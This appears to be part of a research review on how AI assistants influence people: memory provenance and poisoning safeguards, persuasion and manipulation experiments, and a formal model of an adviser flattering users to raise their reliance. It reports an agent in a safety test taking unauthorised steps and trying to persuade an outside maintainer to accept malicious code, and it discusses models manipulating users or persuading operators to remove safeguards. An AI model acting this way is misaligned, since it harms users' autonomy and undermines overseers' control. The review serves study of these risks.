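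Origin labels show the user where a memory came from. ChatGPT can list sources below a reply, such as the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. This takes very little effort, and it could show the accounts employee that the reassuring answer about her invoice relied on an old note. But the list may omit some influences on a reply, and it does not appear in conversations shared through a link. A label that names only the chat where a memory arose would also not show that the words came from a document the user had pasted into that chat.

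Software could enforce a stricter rule that only the user's own statements can become memories. But the model writes each memory in its own words, so the software cannot easily tell which part of the conversation it came from. A cruder rule that is easier to enforce would stop a chat from creating any more memories once the model has read a web page, file or email. This should stop attacks like Rehberger's and Babo's, but a user who uploaded her medical records would have to start a new chat and type out whatever she wanted the assistant to remember.

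Separate memory stores limit how far a bad memory can spread. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can refer to each other but not to chats outside it, and outside chats cannot refer to them. A memory planted while a user plans a holiday in one project therefore cannot affect another project about her taxes. The separation also blocks useful memories, so the diver who keeps the camera details in one project gets the general shopping list everywhere else.

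A temporary chat creates no memories, and the user can choose at the start to keep it from using existing ones. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that memory can draw on. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when they use this memory.

A label showing the note's date would have helped the accounts employee if she had looked at it before paying. Separate memory stores would not have helped, because her old note and new question concerned the same supplier.

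## Persuading a person to act in one conversation

An assistant can have an effect without saved memories or software that runs its output, because a person can read a reply and act on it within minutes. People can also ignore a reply, so the importance of this route depends on how often a conversation changes what they do.

Most research on AI persuasion has measured opinions rather than actions. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk to a model that argues for it, and then ask again. People may agree more strongly the second time without signing, paying for or voting for anything. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured actions too, and their results conflict.

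### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity (*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, 2026). They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then exchanged messages with a model such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 for about seven minutes on average, and rated both again.

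About four in five participants talked to a model that had been instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, the control group, talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. Afterwards, everyone could sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked a button.

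In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models, new instructions and some different petitions, the increase was 19.7 points.

Effects on the other measures were mostly smaller. Participants in the first experiment received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuading model gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of it, about 8p. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for the organisation, up to £3 for 100 clicks, though this effect was not statistically significant without the child poverty petition. When the researchers offered to send the money raised to a different charity, the same group was 11.3 points more likely to stay with the original one, which cost them nothing. In the second experiment, participants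 who had talked to the persuading model were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation.

The control group chatted about something else, so it doesn't show what people would have done after reading a good leaflet about the petition. Some of the rise in signatures may therefore come from spending seven minutes thinking about the cause, rather than from anything a model does especially well.

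### Eight strategies with similar results

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Three were to stir up emotion, to get the participant to imagine regretting inaction, and to describe her as someone who acts on her values. Two were to give facts, either about the issue or about what one person's action achieves. Another, "implementation intentions", was to help her plan when, where and how she would sign, and "commitment escalation" was to lead her from small verbal commitments to larger ones. The last set described all of these and let the model choose.

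All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people into the conversation, since the choice of strategy matters fairly little after that.

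### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

The strategies differed much more in their effects on opinion. Support for the petition rose by 0.02 standard deviations under the weakest strategy and by 0.25 under the strongest. If the strategies got people to sign by changing their opinions, the ones that changed opinions most would probably also have produced the most signatures.

In both experiments, the correlation between the conversations' effect on support for the petition and their effect on signing it was not significantly different from zero. It was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the two effects rose together perfectly.

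These correlations are weak evidence on their own because they rest on few points. With 15 points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The true relationship could therefore be fairly strong. The correlations also compare conditions, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than others.

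The results for factual information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but the two kinds of instruction had almost the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points. In the second, the same instruction was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for signatures. Conditions in which participants reported learning more also had larger effects on opinion (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (slightly negative correlations).

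Other experiments by some of the same researchers also suggest that information is what changes people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to depend largely on how much they can say in a short time.

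### Why the effect on action came from people who already agreed

In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

One reason is that signing is a yes-or-no decision, much like the bank's cut-off of 0.70. Suppose a participant rates a petition 2 out of 7 and a good argument moves her to 4. That raises the average effect on opinion, but she is still only neutral and has no reason to sign. Another participant already rates the petition 6 but has never got round to signing. The conversation gives her a reason to do it now, which adds a signature even though her rating stays at 6.

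Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results in these terms. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because strong supporters were already near the top of the scale and could not go much higher, and concluded that this did not account for it. The comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

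If this interpretation is right, a model can affect behaviour without changing anyone's mind. Whoever runs the model can still influence the outcome by choosing which supporters to mobilise, even though those people are doing something they already favoured. If a chatbot encouraged supporters of one petition and never mentioned the opposing one, the signature counts would diverge even if nobody's opinion changed, and a study that measured only opinions would miss the effect.

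### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The petition experiments did not separate fair arguments from unfair ones. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger, whereas rational persuasion gives them evidence they can examine and reject.

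The researchers, at the AI company Google DeepMind, tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each study compared three groups:

1. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
2. Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out misinformation and deception.
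3. The control group read one-sided arguments on cards, with no AI.

Participants gave their view on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers recorded whether those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards crossed the midpoint, and whether those who started neutral or on the same side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

Each study also measured two commitments. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two supplements, then could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants did not learn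 this until the end.

The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
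| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the models affected belief more than action. In finance, they nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides but did not significantly increase requests for an adviser. In health, neither commitment changed significantly. The models significantly affected only two commitments, signing policy petitions and staking the bonus.

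Petition signing rose by 5 to 7 points, well below the 12.8 and 19.7 points in the British experiments. A stricter comparison probably explains some of the gap, because Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with one-sided arguments on the same subject, while the British experiments used a chat about recycling. A signature also counted only if it supported the side the participant had been given arguments for, so some of the rise may just reflect more people ending up on that side.

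### Differences by subject and country

Success in one subject did not predict success in another. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Among people in the health study who started out neutral or already agreed with the model, 50% of those who talked to the version without manipulative instructions moved strongly towards its position, compared with 58% of those who read cards.

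The cards account for part of this. In finance, they strengthened the views of only 17% of the people whose views had room to strengthen, so they were a weak comparison for the model. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' comments on the finance cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on finance, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health.

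India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries differed from each other less often. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to the tasks but don't show whether AI has a stronger effect in one country than in another.

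### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Another model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Despite this gap, the two models' results for policy were nearly identical, differing by 3 points for changing sides, 1 for signing and none for donating.

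Both models had a side to argue for and could use ordinary arguments. Even the model told to manipulate used none of the eight tactics in about 70% of its replies. Facts and reasons may account for most of the persuasion in both groups, and the tactics may have put off about as many people as they won over.

Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a model may try guilt only after someone has started to resist. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many correlations at once, and the model that counted the tactics was unreliable on borderline cases.

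The result does not extend to every subject. In health, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, but the researchers did not count tactics there, so they could not tell which ones caused the increase. In the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

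### Advice about a £97 prize

The clearest contrary result comes from Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 before making it, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. Each group had about 150 people. The researchers truthfully told the first two groups whether their adviser was an AI or a person, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it.

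| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| From a person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. When they compared AI advice with no advice, "no difference" fitted the data about 2.4 times as well as the alternative, which is weak evidence for no difference. When they compared AI advice with human advice, it fitted 5.2 times as well, which is moderate evidence.

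Yet participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advisers' by 0.91 standard deviations, and rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy by similar margins. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and shared more facts about the charity. This advantage made no detectable difference to how much people gave, although a similar advantage was associated with larger changes of opinion in the debating experiments.

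The content of the advice helps to explain why. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. When the researchers put the donation decision to the AI directly, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts, so in conversation it apparently adapted to what the participant had in mind.

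### Which differences explain the conflict

The donation experiment was far smaller than the others, with about 150 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. But it is unlikely to have missed a large increase, because the reported statistics imply that AI advice did something between lowering the average donation by about £10 and raising it by about £1, compared with no advice.

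In a contrasting experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model raise money for Save the Children from participants who could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The model, instructed to persuade them, raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus over a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6. A 21.3-point increase on £97 would be about £21, far outside the range in the lottery experiment, so sample size can't explain the whole conflict.

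How much people were asked to give up may explain some of it, since a signature or 20p is easier to part with than £20. When bonuses in the first petition experiment were £2 or £4, the extra donation was 12p, or about 4% of the average bonus, close to the overall figure of 4.9%. The effect as a share of the bonus therefore did not fall much when bonuses were larger, but £4 is still a small sum. The lottery makes the comparison less clear, because participants would lose the money they had promised only if they won. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by offering the same persuasive conversation to people with £1 and people with £97 at stake.

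The difference in instructions seems more important. The adviser's only goal in the lottery experiment was to discuss the donation, while the models in the petition and fundraising experiments were trying to get people to take a particular action. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested the effect of this difference in a single setting.

In the experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with the help of a chatbot. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, people chose one 26.8% of the time, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When it was told to promote the sponsored products, they chose one 55.5% of the time, even though a label identified those products and participants had received a warning. The rate fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent, presumably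 because it had to argue less openly. The instruction changed which product people chose, but sales rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Open advice can still affect people's decisions without changing the average decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat.

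If the same thing happened with the £97 prize, some generous participants would have given less and some stingy ones more, and the average would have barely changed. Maier and colleagues did not report such a pattern, and initial plans strongly predicted final donations. Still, an unchanged average does not show that every donor ignored the advice.

### Paid attention and ordinary use

Paying participants to hold a conversation cannot explain why the experiments' results differ, because the lottery experiment did this too. But it limits what all the experiments can show about ordinary use, where people can change the subject or close the window.

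In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

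Eight weeks of use moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation that argued openly moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that corresponds to 1 percentage point and 21 points. Four in ten users in the eight-week group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Those who did encounter it moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The passages they saw about basic income were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument.

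Users who received this treatment were also more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder to get a larger effect would probably lose more users.

This experiment measured opinions, so its result may not carry over to actions. A brief reminder might be enough to get a supporter to sign something, even if it would not convert an opponent. But someone would still have to get people into the conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that strong study results have not translated into real-world persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly suggests that gaining real influence may be harder than persuading people in an experiment.

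Even a successful conversation may have little lasting effect on the person. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new chance to donate and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation. In the debating experiments, the models' effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. But an action can outlast the change of mind behind it, since the charity keeps the money and a signature still counts after the signer has forgotten why she gave it. Daily advice could also have cumulative effects that no single conversation has.

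### Whether the model has a goal of its own

In each of these experiments, the researchers either gave the model a goal or asked it for open-ended advice, so none shows a model deciding for itself to persuade anyone. The participants were members of the public, not the operators who decide how the model runs and whether to shut it down.

That leaves open the old worry that an oracle might win over its operators. The experiments suggest that a model with such an aim could influence some people through text alone, at least when the act takes little effort and they already lean towards it. They provide little evidence about whether it could persuade a trained operator to remove a safeguard. An operator has more reason to be suspicious than someone in a paid survey, but she may also talk to the model for hours every day and have grown to trust it.

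The closest example in this literature comes from a test of an agent, not an advisory model. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes it in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The model took unauthorised steps to solve a cybersecurity challenge that its testers had set. One step was to try to persuade an outsider who maintained a public software project to accept malicious code.

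To show that a model persuades its operator in pursuit of its own goal, researchers would have to leave that goal out of its instructions. They would then have to find that its advice kept pushing the operator towards the same result, even when that result did not help with the task.

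## Reliance that grows over months of advice

An employee who asks an assistant about invoices every day will probably check its first few answers. If they are all correct, she may check later ones less carefully, and after a few months she may stop checking. Although no single answer persuaded her to stop, an error she would have caught in the first week could now lead directly to a wrong payment.

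Reliance is the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice without an independent check. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) built a mathematical model in which an adviser's own messages can raise reliance, and used it to work out which safeguards still limit the harm.

### Oberman's model

The model divides time into rounds. In each round, the adviser sends one message and the person acts. Reliance is a number between 0 and 1, written ε (epsilon). With probability 1 − ε, the person does what she would have done without the adviser, and with probability ε she does what the message recommends. The next state of the world, x(t+1), therefore comes from a mixture:

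x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t))·T₀ + ε(t)·D

Here T₀ gives the chances of each outcome when the person acts on her own, and D gives the chances when she follows the adviser's message. The adviser has no influence at ε = 0, and at ε = 1 it is in effect an agent, because the person carries out whatever it recommends.

Reliance changes from one round to the next by this rule:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

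In the first term, a fraction δ of the existing reliance fades each round. In the second, a message that builds dependence, for instance by flattering the person, turns a fraction η of her remaining independence into reliance. A plain helpful answer has η = 0.

If each dependence-building message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance (η = 0.01) and nothing fades, reliance rises from 0 to 1% after one message and 1.99% after two. It passes 10% after 11 messages and 50% after 69. If 1% of reliance also faded each round (δ = 0.01), it would level off at η/(η + δ), which is 50%.

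The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In every round, it either answers as well as it can or sends a message that builds dependence but is slightly less useful, and so earns *c* less approval. Both kinds of message also earn a bonus of αε, because a user who already relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them more highly. Building dependence therefore lowers the adviser's reward in the current round but raises it in every later one.

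### When building dependence pays

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0. The discount factor γ sets how much future approval counts toward the adviser's reward. At γ = 0.95, approval in the next round counts 95% as much as approval now, and approval in the round after that about 90% as much.

The first dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. After discounting, these gains total 0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or 0.01γ/(1 − γ). They equal the initial loss of 0.1 when γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Below that threshold, the adviser gets the most approval overall by always giving its best answer. With decay included, the threshold is γ* = c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

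At γ = 0.95, the first dependence-building message gains the adviser 0.19 and loses it 0.1. Later messages gain less because the person has less independence left to lose. When reliance is ε, the gain is 0.19(1 − ε), which falls to 0.1 at ε ≈ 0.47. The adviser therefore does best by sending 64 of these messages in a row and answering normally from then on. Reliance doesn't fade in this example, so it stays at about 47%.

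In each round, the person in the example chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. On her own she would always choose the hard task, but both of the adviser's working messages recommend the easy one. At 47% reliance, she does the hard task only about 53% of the time.

The example thus assumes that the advice is bad for her, which most advice isn't. Oberman defends the general result by defining a person's power as what she can guarantee for herself even if the messages are as harmful as possible. She therefore loses power even to an adviser that always recommends the hard task, because she could not fully resist its messages if it stopped doing so. By this demanding standard, someone who follows a good doctor's advice without checking it also loses power, though she may be right to accept the loss.

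### Why a check at launch bounds nothing

An operator might test the adviser before launch, find that people ignore it, and conclude that it can do little harm. In the model, that is a measurement of ε at the start, and ε then changes. With the same rewards, the final level depends on how much the future counts:

| Discount factor γ | Dependence-building messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
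| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.98 | 159 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

All four advisers would pass the same test at launch, when reliance is zero. Oberman proved that knowing reliance at launch is not enough to guarantee any limit on the harm below the largest possible loss, because for any proposed limit, some value of γ makes reliance grow enough for the harm to exceed it.

Checking each message as the adviser sends it doesn't help either. Suppose no message may shift the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes, because she follows it only with probability ε and it cannot shift her behaviour by more than that. A message that builds dependence can even recommend what she was already going to do, so an inspector comparing her behaviour that day with and without the message would find no difference.

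The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds regardless of how long the relationship lasts, but it does not imply that every long relationship ends badly. An operator who knew that γ was 0.90 and also knew the other three numbers could show that this adviser has no reason to build dependence.

### Sessions of 15 and 16 rounds

One safeguard is to reset reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves fewer rounds in which a dependence-building message can raise approval. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round can raise approval in only 14 later ones. The total gain is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for sending the message. One more round raises the gain to 0.102. The break-even length is about 15.6 rounds, so the adviser never builds dependence in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The general formula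 for the break-even length is 1 + ln(ε̂)/ln(γ), where ε̂ is the stopping level of 0.47 and γ is 0.95.

The adviser sends one dependence-building message, in the first round, and reliance reaches only 1% before the reset at round 16. But the incentive to send such messages grows with the length of the session. For 100-round sessions, the same calculation gives 54 of them and reliance of 42%.

A reset removes the adviser's reason for building dependence, but it doesn't limit reliance. If a user's reliance returns to 50% instead of zero at the start of each session, it will be at least 50% throughout. An adviser might also build dependence for another reason, for example because its training made it flattering. Such an adviser could raise reliance from zero to 13% in a session of 15 rounds.

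### What a cap limits, and what neither safeguard repairs

A cap is a limit on reliance that someone outside the conversation enforces. With a cap of 10%, the person in the worked example loses at most a tenth of the value of each round, whatever the adviser does. The adviser still has a reason to push reliance up to the cap.

Oberman's general guarantee for caps is much weaker than this example suggests, because it also has to cover situations where one bad step ruins all the later ones. It limits the loss of guaranteed value to the cap divided by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, a 10% cap gives a limit of 40, although the most anyone could lose is 20. At this γ, only caps below 5% guarantee anything in every situation.

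Enforcing a cap is also hard because nobody can directly set how much another person relies on an assistant. A company could come close by having someone decide a random fifth of its invoices without the assistant, which would keep overall reliance at or below 80%. But the people running this scheme may use the same assistant, and Oberman acknowledges that a cap run by people who rely on AI may not stay independent of it.

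Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Oberman shows this with a world that has one good state and one bad state, and no way back from the bad one. If the adviser always pushes towards the bad state and a cap holds reliance at 5%, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Resets fail in the same way, because restoring the accounts employee's habit of checking will not recover any money she has already paid to a fraudster.

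Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap restricts good advice along with bad and a reset deletes memories that make the advice useful.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people can only follow a message or ignore it. But a driver who is told to leave the motorway might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, using the advice to make her own plan. Oberman points out that someone who can also do this keeps at least as much power as someone who cannot, so the model may overstate how much power she loses.

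Representing reliance as a single number is another simplification, because the accounts employee might accept everything the assistant tells her about due dates but nothing about tax.

Oberman's rule for how reliance grows doesn't match the story that introduces it. In the story, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. Good answers caused that reliance, whereas in the worked example only dependence-building messages increase it. Oberman chose this rule as a worst case that holds whatever the advice is worth. But if good answers do build reliance, it will grow even when the adviser has nothing to gain, and a reset short enough to remove the incentive won't stop it.

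Oberman assumed the approval bonus, αε, rather than measuring it. Without it, the adviser would have no incentive to build dependence. The model's other values are also illustrative. Nobody has fitted the model to data, so 15 rounds is not a recommended length for a conversation with a chatbot.

The model also treats the person's unaided ability as fixed, but she may get worse at a task she no longer does. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of the participants who had an AI system said they used it mainly to get answers directly. When they later worked without it, their solve rate was 11 percentage points lower than before they had used it, and their skip rate was 11 points higher. They had chosen how to use the AI, so part of the gap between them and the other participants may reflect prior differences between the groups. Still, if skills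 fade, restoring the employee's habit of checking invoices will achieve little once she has forgotten how to check them.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in ordinary use. They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might leave users with false beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion. Users might also hand over their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that should express their own values.

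Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

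The conversations that looked most like high reliance were about romance. Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seem to have sent these messages word for word or nearly so, then come straight back to ask what to say next. In one group of about 50 cases, users said they had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

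In 0.018% of conversations, the classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values. That is probably an underestimate, because it includes only people who returned to the same conversation and said so.

These figures are not estimates of ε, because Sharma and colleagues do not count deferring to an AI as disempowering in itself. Someone who followed Claude's advice on every decision might not be counted if the advice suited her values.

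### Why these conversations cannot show cause

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. But conversations in which users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values were rated well below average. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

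This looks like Oberman's approval bonus, but it could also arise because some people already want to be told what to do. They would ask for scripts and be pleased to get them, even if the scripts hadn't changed them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them, but they had no such replies to compare.

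Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Reliance that grew with use would produce this trend, but so would other changes. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. As models improved, fewer users may also have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the rise, since the rates also went up within those subjects. The researchers analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so they could not tell whether anyone's reliance had grown.

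Fang and colleagues ran a trial that assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that the updated results show no significant effect of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. That association doesn't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

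### How often people follow personal advice

Most of the persuasion experiments tested models instructed to persuade people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that simply gave advice. In July 2025, 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

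Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details about them raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following the advice on personal problems had no lasting benefit for how people felt, compared with a chat about hobbies.

People did not become significantly more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice even when it involved large or hard-to-reverse steps. This gives some support to the model's use of one number for reliance at both low and high stakes. But reliance varied by subject, with people following health advice more often (73.0%) than career advice (64.8%).

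The 75.6% figure is a share of people rather than decisions, and it relies on what they remembered and chose to report, so it shouldn't be read as a value of ε. Someone the model advised to exercise more may have already been planning to, which counts as her own behaviour in Oberman's mixture. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone read them, so the study doesn't show whether people would follow dangerous advice.

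Luettgau and colleagues studied only one conversation per person, so they could not observe reliance growing. They found that people with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice. Growing reliance could explain this, but it may also be that people who like taking advice from AI use it more.

### Whether reliance grows with use

Several experiments followed the same people for days or weeks. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model kept nothing between sessions. For the second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the third, it received a profile drawn from a questionnaire.

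In all three groups, participants' willingness to take the model's advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and their feeling of closeness to it rose by 0.19. They also came to rate it as more competent and more useful. Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised models than from the non-personalised one, perhaps because it was unsettling that the model seemed to know them.

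These results fit the idea that reliance grows with use, but they have two weaknesses. Every group talked to a model, so there was no comparison group that only took the same survey five times to show how answers would have drifted without the advice. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten participants who did not finish, and people who disliked the advice may have been more likely to drop out.

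Akbulut and colleagues also tested behaviour, but only once, after the last session. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object, believing that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. Some of the model's suggestions were impossible, and personalisation did not make people accept more of them. Participants whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the group without one, but this result is weak because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. It is also not obviously harmful, since a sensible user would accept good suggestions.

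A longer experiment comes closer to testing messages that build dependence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. One version affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

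People generally still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming version than with the neutral one. They also expressed a stronger intention to act on the affirming version's advice. So the style of the messages seems to affect reliance, as Oberman assumed.

The timing fits the model less well. The difference between the two groups appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. Under Oberman's rule, the groups should have started level and moved apart with each conversation. Among the conversation measures, only people's sense that the AI understood them rose over time. Their intention to act on its advice did not rise, which conflicts with the growing willingness in the five-day study.

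*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a three-week study in which people increasingly used a flattering model to interpret and judge their personal lives. The study does not show that flattery caused the increase. It was statistically significant for the flattering model and not for a balanced one, but a direct comparison found practically no difference between the two trends (p = 0.990).

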